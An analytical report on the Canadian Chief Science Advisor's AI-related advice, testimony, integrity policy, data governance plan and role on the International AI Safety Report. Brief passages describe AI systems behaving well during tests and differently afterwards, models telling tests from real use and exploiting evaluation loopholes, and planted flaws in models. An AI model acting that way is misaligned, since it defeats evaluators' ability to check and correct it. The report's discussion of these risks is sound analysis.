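# The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada on artificial intelligence

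## The office and the kinds of advice it gives on AI

The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada advises the federal government on science. It dates from September 2017, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau appointed Mona Nemer, a molecular geneticist and former vice-president of research at the University of Ottawa, as Chief Science Advisor. Canada had had such a post before, and in the Government of Canada's *Statement from the Minister of Science and Sport* (2019), Kirsty Duncan, then the minister, spoke of having "reinstated" it. The office's role is "strictly advisory", according to its *Annual Report of the Chief Science Advisor 2024-2025*, so it does not make rules or decide policy.

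In that report, the office sorts its work into four areas. Science advice means getting the knowledge of scientists inside and outside government to decision-makers. Science promotion covers research excellence, the adoption of new technology and open access to government-sponsored research. Science diplomacy is work with other countries. Public engagement, which the office labels "science champion", is the effort to interest Canadians in science and its value.

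Almost anything to do with AI fits within those four areas, but none makes the office responsible for AI. The formal functions on the office's home page are narrower, covering public access to government science, the freedom of federal scientists to speak about their work, the use of scientific analysis in government decisions, and the quality of federal research and science advice. When Trudeau reappointed Nemer in 2024, the Prime Minister's Office said her office had advised on subjects such as the pandemic, future emergencies, open science, scientific integrity and Arctic research. It did not list AI, although Nemer mentioned its "responsible development" in her own remarks for the announcement.

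Trudeau said in 2017 that Nemer would advise him, the science minister and other members of cabinet as needed, and the office reprinted his statement in its *Chief Science Advisor Annual Report 2018-19*. The minister she now deals with most is Mélanie Joly, who heads Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which handles industry, science and much of AI policy. Ten federal departments and agencies also have their own science advisors, and the office convenes them every month.

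Nemer's current term, which follows reappointments in 2020 and 2022, is for three years from 25 September 2024, leaving about nine months as of December 2026. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *SMP 2026 Delegates Selected* (2026), a September 2026 announcement for a program that brings scientists together with parliamentarians, still lists her as Chief Science Advisor. The post itself is less secure than her term because, without an act of Parliament to make it permanent, it depends on the government of the day. A parliamentary committee recommended such an act in 2022, and Nemer (2026) reminded the committee of this recommendation in *Science Advice*, her speaking notes for a June 2026 hearing.

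### What each kind of source can prove

The office's views on AI reach the public in several forms, and they are not worth the same as evidence.

A formal recommendation is advice that the office has published in a report or model policy under its own name. It is the firmest kind because anyone can check the wording and date and compare them with what departments did, though publication alone doesn't show that anyone took the advice. One example is the office's 2025 report calling for a national framework to govern scientific data. An MP questioned Nemer about the report at a hearing, and the transcript is on openparliament.ca.

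The office gives informal advice in conversation with ministers or officials, and outsiders learn of it only if someone mentions it later. Nemer's talks with Minister Solomon about the federal AI strategy are an example. The public knows of them from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 8 June 2026. Her account is good evidence that the talks took place, since she gave it to a parliamentary committee, but it reveals little about what she advised because she named only the topics. Informal advice can also lead to a request for fuller advice. On intellectual property from federally funded research, Nemer said that the office had given "some informal advice" and that the minister had now asked for a more developed version.

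Speeches and testimony show what Nemer was prepared to say in public on a given day, and in testimony the questioner usually picks the subject. In June 2026, she told an MP that data centres in Canada do not give the country sovereign AI (AI capacity under its own control) unless the algorithms are Canadian too. The MP had invited her to discuss that point. She repeated it to another MP later in the hearing, so she had not misspoken, but an answer of a few sentences is not backed by an expert panel or published reasoning.

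The Youth Council is a panel of students and early-career scientists, aged 18 to 28 when they join, who advise Nemer and write reports in their own name. Its report on AI gives its members' views. Nemer forwarded it to the minister, which shows that she thought it worth reading but doesn't necessarily mean she endorses every recommendation in it.

The last kind is the office's account of its own activity, mostly in annual reports. These reports are reliable on dates and attendance, such as Nemer's role as master of ceremonies at a G7 conference on AI in 2018, but their claims of influence need more care. In its 2024-25 report, the office wrote that its follow-up to a review of Arctic research logistics was "measurably advancing the cause of Arctic research". A press interview, discussions in a federal working group and a parliamentary report that used the review as a source are the only support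 for this claim, and they show attention but don't measure any advance.

One document can contain several of these kinds. The June 2026 transcript includes testimony, an account of informal advice and praise for the Youth Council, and each statement deserves the weight appropriate to its kind.

### The hearing of 8 June 2026

Nemer was at the committee that day to give a second briefing on her mandate. The government had released AI for All, its national AI strategy, the week before, and MPs repeatedly raised it. But the hearing is most useful for what it revealed about when the government consults the office and when it does not.

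Nemer confirmed in a letter of 2 June that Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada had not consulted her about the closure of agricultural research centres. She wrote that, if consulted, she would have recommended following scientific evidence and best practice, usually through an arm's-length expert group. Tony Baldinelli, a Conservative MP, later raised the closures at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research. By his figures, the science branch accounted for 364 of the department's 665 proposed layoffs. When he asked Nemer whether she was disappointed, she said that it is "always nice to be consulted" and that "there is no obligation to be consulted."

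Nemer said nobody had consulted her office about an amendment to pesticide law, the closing of a federal food-inspection laboratory in Quebec, the designation of major projects as being in the national interest, the cuts to science across departments, or a $200 million spaceport in Nova Scotia. ISED also did not consult her before it cut $20 million from its Strategic Science Fund. "I didn't have to be consulted on this," she said. This case is perhaps the most striking, because ISED is Joly's own department and the one Nemer has the closest contact with.

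On AI, by contrast, the minister responsible for the strategy and his office had consulted the Chief Science Advisor "through different channels", and she described the conversations as substantive. Joly had also recently asked her for recommendations on how to speed up the commercialization of research, and for closer tracking of what research investments achieve. The office does advise ministers, then, but at their invitation, so the importance of a scientific question doesn't indicate whether the office had any say in it.

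Departments have their own scientific advisors, and Nemer explained that the government normally brings her complex issues that involve several departments or sectors. AI fits that description better than a single laboratory does, but this practice does not explain why the government left her out of decisions on cuts that affected science in most departments.

Her access to the top of government was also more limited than the mandate suggests. An MP who had asked her in November 2025 whether she had met Prime Minister Mark Carney since the April 2025 election later asked again. She still had not, but expected to meet him in the coming weeks. She had met his chief of staff and several of his ministers, and was in "very regular contact" with Joly. She thought she had been able to do her job without a one-on-one conversation with the prime minister. That may well be right for AI, where the responsible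 ministers were drafting policy, but it is harder to reconcile with Trudeau's 2017 description of the job as advising the prime minister first.

Nemer called herself a scientific advisor and "not a legislative adviser", and declined to judge how governments change laws. An MP asked whether the office tracks the results of federally funded health research in poor communities. It does not, and Nemer told the committee that the office has no audit function. The same limit applies to AI, where the office can recommend indicators for a strategy, as Nemer did in general terms that day, but has no standing power to check a department's results against them.

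On 2 October 2026, after the hearing, Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Nemer was a member of an older federal body, the Advisory Council on AI, until March 2025. The office's mandate still does not guarantee that the government will hear its advice on AI.

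### AI in the annual reports

The annual reports are the longest continuous record of the office's work, and even the first mentions AI, though only briefly. That report covers 2018, and Duncan marked its release in a Government of Canada statement on 11 March 2019. It mentions AI in three places. The first lists AI and ocean microplastics as fields in which the office supported international cooperation. The second describes the G7 conference in Montreal in December 2018, where Nemer was master of ceremonies, as "an excellent showcase for Canada's leadership in this field". Only the third involves advice. The office recommended a coordinated approach to issues that cut across the mandates of federal organizations, and gave AI as one example alongside climate science, oceans, energy and pandemics.

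In its second report, which covers the fifteen months to March 2020, the Office of the Chief Science Advisor (2020) mentioned AI while discussing other topics. Nemer moderated a panel on data in health emergencies that included the founder of BlueDot, which uses AI to track and predict the spread of infectious disease. Expert panels she had convened on the renewal of federal laboratories concluded that planners should prepare for new technologies, including AI. By the time the report came out, the pandemic had taken over much of the office's work.

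The Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Chief Science Advisor Annual Report 2020-21* opens with the scientific response to COVID-19, and its *Annual Report of the Chief Science Advisor 2021–2022* (2022) opens with science in emergencies. The 2022-23 report was the first after the renewal of Nemer's mandate in the fall of 2022.

AI appeared in the opening message of the following year's report, the Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Chief Science Advisor Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). Nemer wrote there that the office had worked to create conditions in which Canada could contribute to "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing". The departmental science advisors had received a briefing on generative AI, and one of them had championed an in-house AI tool at the National Research Council, which launched it in April 2024 as a more secure alternative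 to consumer chatbots. The office was also planning roundtables on a national biodiversity data repository with an AI platform. Most of this describes activities, and the roundtables were intended to produce recommendations later.

The 2024-25 report is where AI gets real space. It takes up the largest part of a chapter on emerging technologies, ahead of quantum computing and ocean-based carbon capture. The chapter begins with praise for Canada's standing in the field, counting three Turing Awards and a Nobel Prize. It then turns to the federal strategy for AI computing infrastructure, whose emphasis the Office of the Chief Science Advisor called "especially welcome". After that come the Youth Council's activities, Nemer's place on the expert advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, and a good deal of diplomacy:

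- The Canada–France Joint Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation, which Nemer co-chairs, issued a call in mid-2024 for research proposals on generative AI and on the security and safety of embedded AI.
- Nemer and that committee had input into the Canada–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence of September 2024.
- In October 2024 Canada and Italy announced a 14-member Joint Advisory Group on AI, with Nemer as a co-chair, which chose AI in health and AI in science as its priorities.
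- At a conference in Tangier in November 2024, Nemer argued for international norms and standards for the ethical use of AI.

Despite its length, the AI part of the chapter contains no formal recommendation from the office to the Canadian government. It mostly reports and celebrates meetings and partnerships. The office's advice on AI is in other chapters. The environment chapter covers the March 2025 report in which the office recommended options for the biodiversity repository, with AI tools for analysis, prediction and forecasting. In the security chapter, the office argued that AI can transform science only if researchers organize their data well, and promised a report on data governance. The chapter on the state of Canadian science briefly discusses revising the model scientific integrity policy to deal with generative AI.

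The office's separate statements add little on AI. Its *Statements and Commentary* page lists nine, going back to 2019, and only the newest, a 9 December 2025 statement on cooperation with Italy, has AI in its title.

As of August 2026, the latest report on the Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Annual Reports* page was for 2024-25, which ended in March 2025; there was none for 2025-26. The office published its data governance report and the government released AI for All after March 2025, so the evidence on both has to come from the publications themselves and Nemer's public statements.

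## AI in research and control over scientific data

Since March 2025, the office has published two sets of formal recommendations that bear on AI: a plan for governing scientific data (July 2025) and a revised model policy on scientific integrity (February 2026). Both are relevant to scientists who want to use AI on sensitive data, as is Nemer's testimony on sovereign AI.

A hypothetical epidemiologist at the Public Health Agency of Canada holds 5,000 hospital records. She wants a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the doctors' notes and mark every patient who reacted badly to a drug. The agency is one of 25 federal bodies that must have a scientific integrity policy.

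### What the integrity policy requires

The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada's *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity* (2026) mentions AI only in one rule, one kind of misconduct and a definition.

Under the rule, employees may use generative AI only with "human oversight", control and "careful review". They must also respect information security, privacy and intellectual property, disclose their use of AI, and follow existing guidelines. Presenting "text, images, or software from prompts" as an author's own work without disclosure is listed as misconduct, alongside fabrication and plagiarism. The definition of generative AI covers tools that produce content from a user's instructions, such as ChatGPT, but excludes basic aids such as spelling checkers.

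The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada's *Model Policy on Scientific Integrity*, first issued in 2018, originally had no entry on AI in its lists of good conduct and breaches. That version listed nine breaches. The new version lists twelve, and the three additions concern AI, Indigenous partners and research security.

The epidemiologist may use the model, but she has to disclose this when she publishes. She also has to disclose if it wrote the code for her statistics. She remains responsible for any errors, because the policy reserves authorship for contributors who accept responsibility for the contents.

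The policy does not specify how much checking counts as careful review. Rereading all 5,000 notes would defeat the purpose of using AI. Rereading 200 would give an estimate of the error rate, but the policy sets neither a sample size nor an acceptable rate. Leaving these open is probably right for a policy that covers both the Canadian Space Agency and the national archives, but departments then have the difficult task of setting them.

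The definition also excludes conventional classifiers, which is odd because they too can be biased and hard to interpret. If she trained one on the same records instead of using the language model, it would produce a risk score without a prompt, so the AI rule would no longer apply. Only the policy's general duties, such as rigour and record-keeping, would cover her work.

In *Taking Stock of Canada's Federal Policy on Scientific Integrity* (2026), a review of six years of integrity policies, the Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada gave its reasons for adding AI. It saw "enormous potential for scientific progress" in generative AI, along with new problems of transparency, reproducibility and accountability. It also noted that the European Union had already added AI to its code of conduct for researchers.

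The new rule helps least with reproducibility. Disclosure supports transparency and human oversight supports accountability, but to make her work reproducible, the epidemiologist has to rely on an older duty to keep complete records so that others can verify or repeat it. With a language model, that should mean saving the prompts, the settings and the exact version, although the policy doesn't say this explicitly. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can still retire that version, after which nobody can repeat the analysis exactly.

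Nemer described the hazards more fully in a May 2026 interview with McGill Health e-News, connected with her lecture at McGill University. She called AI "a powerful partner in discovery", but warned that it can reproduce or amplify biases, produce inaccurate output, and obscure how it reached a conclusion.

Inaccurate output is the easiest of these to catch, since the epidemiologist can compare the model's labels with the notes. Bias is harder to catch because a good overall error rate can hide it. If the model misses more reactions in notes written in French, she will find out only by checking each language separately. Checking the labels does little about hidden reasoning, because the model's justification for a label, however fluent, may not reflect how it arrived at that label.

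Nemer advised young scientists in every discipline to acquire AI literacy, in which she included data science, AI methods, research integrity, cybersecurity and responsible innovation. The model policy requires departments to support training in responsible conduct, research ethics, research security, open science and data management, but does not list AI.

### Whom the policy binds

The policy applies only to employees of the department or agency that adopts it, a narrower scope than the "federally supported research" Nemer described in the McGill interview. University researchers with federal grants follow a separate framework, which the granting agencies planned to update in 2026, according to University Affairs' *Granting agencies grapple with scientific fraud*. The policy doesn't bind contractors either. Departments need only inform them of it and encourage them to comply, so a company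 that sells the epidemiologist access to a language model has no duties under it.

The office's text does not bind even federal employees until their department adopts it. The requirement to have a policy comes from 2017 agreements between the Treasury Board, which acts as the government's employer, and the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union. *Scientific Integrity Policies*, a notice from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to heads of human resources, told departments with ten or more employees in either of two science job groups to write their own policies in consultation with the union. Those groups had 13,492 employees in the office's 2025 survey, which left out two large science agencies for lack of data. The policies also cover anyone else who manages, reviews or uses a department's research, although the office found that some departments persistently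 misread this.

Departments may adapt the model policy, but the office found all the existing policies "very similar, if not identical" to it, and the one at Global Affairs Canada follows its wording closely. Departments will therefore probably adopt the AI rule intact, but they may be slow to do so. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada's *Updated Model Policy on Scientific Integrity (2026)*, a web page about the revision, gives the end of 2019 as the deadline for the original policies. Twenty departments had one in January 2020, and all 25 did by early 2025. The new text has a blank for each department's starting date, and the AI rule doesn't bind a department's researchers until the department fills it in.

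People also might not know whether she followed it. As of March 2025, 21 of the 25 departments had no plan in effect for measuring whether their policies worked, and seven of those had not begun to write one. Only one department reported having surveyed its employees to find out. The annual compliance figures look better, with 19 departments reporting at least 80% of the required measures, but these figures are self-reported and mostly record whether procedures exist.

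Her project may also need approval from a research ethics board, since the policy applies national ethics rules to research involving humans. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada found that these boards have limited capacity to help departments that don't have their own, and suggested a shared service. It also raised the possibility of a Treasury Board instrument that would make integrity policies mandatory across government. That seems the more promising route to consistent rules on AI, since the office can't compel departments.

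In *Scientific integrity for a changing world*, Findlay and Nemer (2026) wrote of the amendments to the federal policy that "we are not convinced that they are sufficient". They proposed a global covenant to which people who conduct, manage, review or use research could publicly commit. It could reach university and company scientists, whom the federal policy does not cover. But their main worries are politicization and misinformation, and a pledge to shared principles would not specify how many notes the epidemiologist should reread.

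### The plan for scientific data

The rules on conduct are of limited use if the records are unreliable or impossible to combine. *Towards a National Scientific Data Governance Framework* (2025), published by the Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada, describes a fragmented system in which many organizations decide separately how to store, describe and share data. Without common standards, researchers struggle to combine datasets. The paper also describes security across the system as "often insufficient". For the epidemiologist, fragmentation could mean that two hospitals record the same drug reaction under different codes, leading the model to treat the reactions as different.

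Nemer convened an expert committee on scientific data governance in late 2023. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada's *Advisory Committee on Canadian Scientific Data Governance* presents this as the next step after a 2020 roadmap for open science, which had begun with access to publications. Another reason was that Canadian researchers need a working data system to attract international funding, such as the European Union's Horizon Europe program. Amy Buckland and David Castle co-chaired the committee, and the report names 14 other members. The office issued the recommendations as its own, though they "draw on" the committee's deliberations, according to the office's *Data Governance* page.

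There are five:

1. Designate a national "focal point", an organization to build agreement among the groups that produce and use scientific data. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada could launch it with the office, starting with ocean data, Arctic data and social statistics.
2. Find leaders within each data domain, meaning a community that shares similar data and practices. They would persuade their own communities to adopt common standards and pool resources.
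3. Adopt shared standards and tools. The focal point and the domains would review what already exists, look for gaps, and promote a baseline for quality, security and compatibility.
4. Strengthen security, with regular monitoring and audits. The federal government would work with its intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, its shared computing department, the Alliance and CANARIE, which runs the national research network.
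5. Train more data architects and engineers, and improve data literacy among scientists. The focal point would assess shortages and support training together with domain leaders and educational institutions.

In its argument about scientific data, the office cited AI mainly as a reason to act soon. It argued that data gain their value through reuse and that AI makes reuse far more productive, and it listed "AI-enabled analytics" among the purposes of shared standards. Nemer gave the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research an example in June 2026. Past clinical trials have already established the toxicity of many molecules, so an algorithm that could predict toxicity would spare researchers from repeating some of that work. This is possible only if someone has kept the trial results in a usable form and has the right to share them.

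The plan does not settle which AI systems may process scientific data, or whether a company may train its models on that data. These omissions matter most in health. The office classed clinical records as "real world data", which it called messy and likely to raise questions of privacy or ownership. It left health out of the three pilots but said it might join later, after some help. Starting with better-organized data is a sensible way to test the framework, but it postpones the highest-risk case. The plan also assigns no task to the provinces, which run the hospitals that hold most of these records.

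Canada already has part of a solution in the system that gives researchers access to Statistics Canada data. In March 2026, an MP asked Nemer about secure settings for analysing sensitive data, and she took the question to refer to this system. She told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that Canada had shown this could work "under certain conditions", though it had "a long way to go" technologically. The same approach would suit an epidemiologist, who could run a model where the records are held instead of sending them elsewhere.

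In June 2026, 11 months after the framework's publication, Nemer still described it as something her office had "recently proposed". She mentioned no government decision to adopt it or to name a focal point. The office has said it will monitor national progress.

### Whether sovereign AI needs Canadian algorithms

At the end of the June hearing, an MP relayed a Quebec official's concern that the CLOUD Act exposes Quebecers' health data. That 2018 US law lets American authorities use legal process to obtain data from US providers, even when the servers are in another country. Nemer agreed that securing control over data was urgent. She said Canada would remain vulnerable until its data belonged to it, stayed in the country and were used with "algorithms developed here".

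Together with her earlier answer that day, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Canada has sovereign AI only if it controls its data and what AI does with them.
- A data centre in Canada determines where the data are, which is not enough to control how software uses them.
- If the software is foreign, someone outside Canada keeps that control.
- Canada therefore needs its own algorithms as well as its own data centres.

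Nemer's case depends mostly on her claim about foreign software, for which she gave no argument. She also said that algorithms should be "developed and performed here". These are separate conditions, because a Canadian company can run its model on servers abroad and a Canadian hospital can run a foreign model on its own servers.

"Control" can mean legal control, technical control or ownership, and one party can have one of these without the others. Legal control depends on which countries' courts and governments can demand the data or restrict their use. Technical control belongs to whoever can read the data, change the software or switch it off. Ownership means having rights in the data, the machines and the model.

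Suppose first that a US-owned cloud company stores the epidemiologist's records in Toronto. Nemer is right that the location doesn't fully protect them, but the weakness comes from the American legal claim on the company, not from algorithms. Replacing a foreign model with a Canadian one on the same servers would leave that claim in place. Encryption helps if only the agency holds the keys, because the company could then hand over only scrambled data. But a language model ordinarily has to process the notes unscrambled, so the protection is weakest during the analysis.

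Suppose an agency scientist downloads a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and installs it on an agency computer with no outside connection. The developer never sees the records and can't alter or withdraw her copy. She can keep the same version for years, which solves the reproducibility problem. This is still not sovereign AI by Nemer's definition, because the algorithm was not developed in Canada, but it gives the agency most of the control that Nemer's argument is about.

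| Arrangement | Legal control | Technical control | Ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian model on a US-owned cloud in Canada | Canadian law applies, but US authorities can also make demands through the company | The cloud company runs the machines | Canadians own the model; the company owns the machines |
| Foreign chatbot on its developer's servers abroad | Foreign law reaches the data | The developer runs and can change everything | The developer owns the model |
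| Foreign open-weight model on federal machines in Canada | Canadian law governs the data; a licence may limit use of the model | The agency can test, freeze or switch off its copy | The government owns the machines; the developer may keep rights in the model |

There are still reasons to want Canadian developers. The agency can't easily find out what a foreign company trained its model on. The model could have biases or a deliberately planted flaw, and the agency would depend on the same company, or another foreign one, for a better version. A Canadian model would ease some of these problems of trust and long-term dependence, but they don't show that a foreign algorithm always gives foreigners control of the data. Nemer's conclusion that data centres alone are not enough is sound, and it is directly relevant to federal spending under the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. However, the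 argument she gave the committee doesn't justify requiring the algorithms to be Canadian.

Neither published document contains that requirement. The data report says only that Canada must evaluate digital infrastructure with data sovereignty in mind. The integrity policy restricts where the records can go, but not the nationality of the model. Employees doing research with outside organizations need explicit approval to share sensitive research information with them. Pasting patient notes into a commercial chatbot would plausibly break that rule, and would probably breach the AI rule's privacy condition. Running the open-weight model on the agency's own computer would avoid both problems, provided she reviews the output and discloses the use.

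The policy is stricter when the records contain information from First Nations patients. Research with Indigenous partners must then follow principles that include OCAP, a First Nations standard for ownership, control, access and possession. Partners who contributed data must have a chance to help interpret the results before publication. The epidemiologist would need to agree with them on who may hold and use the records, even if she used a Canadian-built model on a Canadian server.

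## Risk, public trust and international rules

Nemer made her most direct public statement on AI risk in a speech of about 300 words to science and technology ministers in Kyoto on 5 October 2025. In *Science, Technology and Innovation for Future Society*, Nemer (2025) argued that governments cannot treat trust in AI as "an afterthought" if they want its full benefits. AI systems cross borders freely, so she argued that the frameworks that govern them must too. She called for compatible standards, transparent and trusted ways of evaluating AI, and quick sharing of lessons when problems arise. She cited biotechnology as a precedent, crediting it with life-saving medicines such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

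Suppose a Canadian company sells a hospital in Osaka software that reads chest X-rays. With compatible standards, Japanese regulators could use the Canadian test results, because both countries would define and count errors the same way. They would still need to check the software on Japanese patients, since a low error rate in Toronto doesn't guarantee one in Osaka. With transparent evaluation, the hospital could see how the testers arrived at their figures. If the software began to miss tumours in Toronto, the hospital in Osaka would soon hear of it.

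If testers publish all their test cases, developers can train on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the software will do with new patients. Testers can publish their methods and keep the cases secret, but then outsiders can't fully check the result. Nemer didn't discuss this trade-off between transparency and reliable testing, who would write the standards, or whether they would be binding. That is normal for so short a speech, but it leaves governments with a general direction and no specific proposal.

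### Bias, misuse and loss of control

The speech gives bias and misuse as examples of the risks studied by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that works with counterpart institutes abroad. Nemer credited these institutes with "making sure" that AI rests on science, fairness and interpretability, which overstates what research on risks does.

She did not mention loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. She also did not mention job losses, or name cyberattacks or biological weapons, though both would count as misuse. She introduced bias and misuse with "such as", so the omission isn't evidence that she thinks loss of control is unlikely. But she also left it out of her testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research in June 2026, where the danger she described came from "bad actors or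 the bad use of the technology".

The gap matters because her remedies suit some risks better than others. Testers can measure bias in a finished system, but loss of control is harder to test for, partly because a system might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group has also advised the government and the institute on AI risks since February 2025, according to the Government of Canada. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The group's work may be why Nemer has concentrated on trust and cooperation.

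### Canada's seat on the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to manage them. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. In its 2024-25 annual report, the Office of the Chief Science Advisor wrote that Nemer sat on the expert advisory panel, chaired by Bengio, that "authored" the first full edition, and that this edition was published in February 2025.

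The office's account only partly matches the safety report. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed Nemer as Canada's nominee to the panel, separately from the writing group, and stated that the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio chaired the report, and the panel advised him. The report was published in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit where Nemer attended what the office called the release. The office correctly described the panel's members as nominees of 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD.

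Saying that Nemer "authored" the safety report could lead readers to treat its findings as her own. Under the report's disclaimer, the findings cannot be treated as the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. The slip is understandable, because the report lists the panel among its 96 contributing experts. The procedures that the UK government (2024) published for the project allowed the report to note dissenting views, but a panel member who recorded no dissent did not necessarily endorse every finding.

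Nemer kept her seat on the panel for the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025, when the new edition was in preparation, lists her as Canada's member. The recommended citation in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also includes her among more than 90 names. That doesn't make her one of the writers, since the citation also covers panel members, who "provided technical feedback only".

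The differences between the two editions make it even harder to infer her priorities from them. The 2025 edition has sections on both bias and loss of control. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which kept loss of control but removed bias, the first risk Nemer named in Kyoto, as a topic.

The UK government also expects panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Nemer's office publicized the first edition in its annual report, but she didn't mention either edition in Kyoto or at the June 2026 hearing, although trust in AI came up on both occasions.

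The panel's membership also shows how difficult it could be to agree on the cross-border frameworks she wants. The United States had a nominee for the 2025 edition and was still on the UK's list in July 2025, but it is not among the 29 countries in the 2026 edition, which include China. If the country with most of the leading AI companies stays out of a joint review of evidence, getting it to accept joint rules will probably be harder.

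### Whether use builds trust

At the June 2026 hearing, an MP told Nemer about a protest in Hamilton, Ontario, where people had said they wanted no AI of any kind. Her reply, together with a later answer about AI in public services, amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Public distrust of AI is costly. Countries that distrusted earlier technologies became less prosperous, at least in the sector concerned.
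2. Use builds trust. The more people use AI, the more they will trust it or know how to use it well.
3. A clear policy framework must reassure people about bad actors and bad uses.
4. People must know when AI has handled their file. Otherwise a backlash could set adoption back.

She concluded that Canada should speed up adoption and put guardrails in place at the same time.

The first premise is plausible, although Nemer named no country and gave no figures. The premise also depends on whether the technology deserves trust. If hospital staff refuse a tool that misses one tumour in five, their distrust protects patients. Nemer compared AI with computers and biotechnology in cases where refusing them was a mistake, but nobody can know in advance that refusing any given AI system would also be a mistake.

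The third premise is sound but incomplete if it refers only to bad actors. A well-meaning hospital can buy a biased tool and use it exactly as instructed. "Bad use" might cover this case, but it needs a different guardrail, such as independent testing instead of the policing needed for fraud.

The second premise most needs evidence, and Nemer offered none. If a survey found that 70% of regular AI users trust AI and only 30% of non-users do, use may have built the trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it. Researchers could test this by giving some people access at random and surveying everyone again several months later. Nemer did suggest measuring whether efforts to improve AI literacy change people's views. That would be useful, but without a comparison group, the results would also include the effect of any AI news during that time.

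Other officials have put trust before use. In a foreword to the 2025 safety report, the French and British ministers Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle wrote that there would be no adoption without safety, and that "safety brings trust". Nemer's Kyoto speech is closer to their view than to her own testimony eight months later. Her comments on pesticides to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research are also closer to the ministers' view. She said that governments keep public trust by stating clearly why they change the rules, which makes trust depend on explanation rather than use.

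Both orders are probably right, for different people. An office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot sees its mistakes and can stop using it, so experience can raise or lower her trust in it. A man whose benefits claim is processed by an AI system sees only the result. He didn't choose the system and can't learn its error rate from one decision, so any trust he has must come from rules set beforehand.

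The fourth premise is the strongest part of the argument because it covers people whom the second leaves out. But a notice that "AI was used" would not tell a claimant much. The system might have sorted the claim into a queue or recommended refusing it. The claimant would need to know which, and how to get a person to review the claim. Nemer called disclosure "absolutely essential" without saying how much detail it should include.

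Using AI can also lead people to trust it too much. Bengio and colleagues define "passive loss of control" as broad adoption weakening human control because people rely on AI too heavily. For example, an office worker who has seen AI write 50 good letters may not read the 51st. Nemer's point about knowing how to use AI well partly addresses this problem, and it is easier to defend than the claim that using AI produces trust.

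Whether trust or use comes first matters for policy because the government wants much more use. AI for All aims to raise business adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. If Nemer is right that use builds trust, trust should grow along with adoption. If trust has to come first, distrust could keep adoption well below the target until the guardrails are working.

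### The comparison with biotechnology

Nemer used biotechnology as her model in both Kyoto and Ottawa. The comparison supports her on one important point, that strict rules need not stop a useful technology. Regulators require evidence from trials before a company can sell a new medicine, and companies still develop medicines. Biotechnology also resembles AI in that the same knowledge can cure people or harm them.

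The comparison with vaccines is weaker on testing. A vaccine has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, so a regulator knows what to test. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and its developer can change it after the test. Bengio and colleagues also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which a vaccine can't do. Control over supply also differs, because making a vaccine takes a factory, while anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run an open-weight model.

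Biotechnology did not lead to a single regulatory framework across borders. Europe and North America regulated genetically modified crops very differently for decades, even though both had capable regulators and much the same evidence.

The mRNA vaccines are an imperfect example of public trust. An MP who is a physician, citing the Canadian Public Health Association, told the June hearing that vaccine hesitancy had accounted for about 2,800 deaths in Canada. Millions of Canadians had taken the vaccines by then and regulators had approved them, but that had not persuaded everyone. Nemer replied that people who distrust vaccines also distrust other things that governments and institutions do. If the same is true of AI, some of the distrust is directed at institutions, and more practice with chatbots will do little to reduce it.

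### What the diplomatic work committed anyone to

Before Kyoto, Nemer had already called for international rules at the November 2024 conference in Tangier, which brings together leaders from the Mediterranean, African and Arab regions. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor described her as an emissary for Canadian leadership in AI. Her call was not binding, and it was less specific than the Youth Council's later call for the G7 to make AI safety a priority.

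The Canada–France declaration of September 2024 has more authority because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron issued it. It commits both countries to promoting AI that respects the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and to working more closely on AI capabilities. However, the commitment to promote such AI is so general that it would be hard to show either country had broken it, and the office's account of the declaration includes no deadline, budget or duty for companies.

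The Canada–France AI research call of mid-2024 was more concrete because it could lead to projects. It is less clear whether any resulted, because the office reported eight awards from the same joint committee's call on quantum technologies but gave no figure for the AI call.

The advisory group with Italy has the most detailed mandate. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group (JAG) on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms of Reference*, the group chooses priorities for cooperation, plans calls for proposals, encourages agreements between research bodies and draws up work plans. Each country has a co-chair and six other members, who serve renewable two-year terms and meet two or three times a year. Canada's original members included the president of a federal granting agency and Meta's vice-president for AI research. The group has no shared budget, so it relies on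 others to fund the research.

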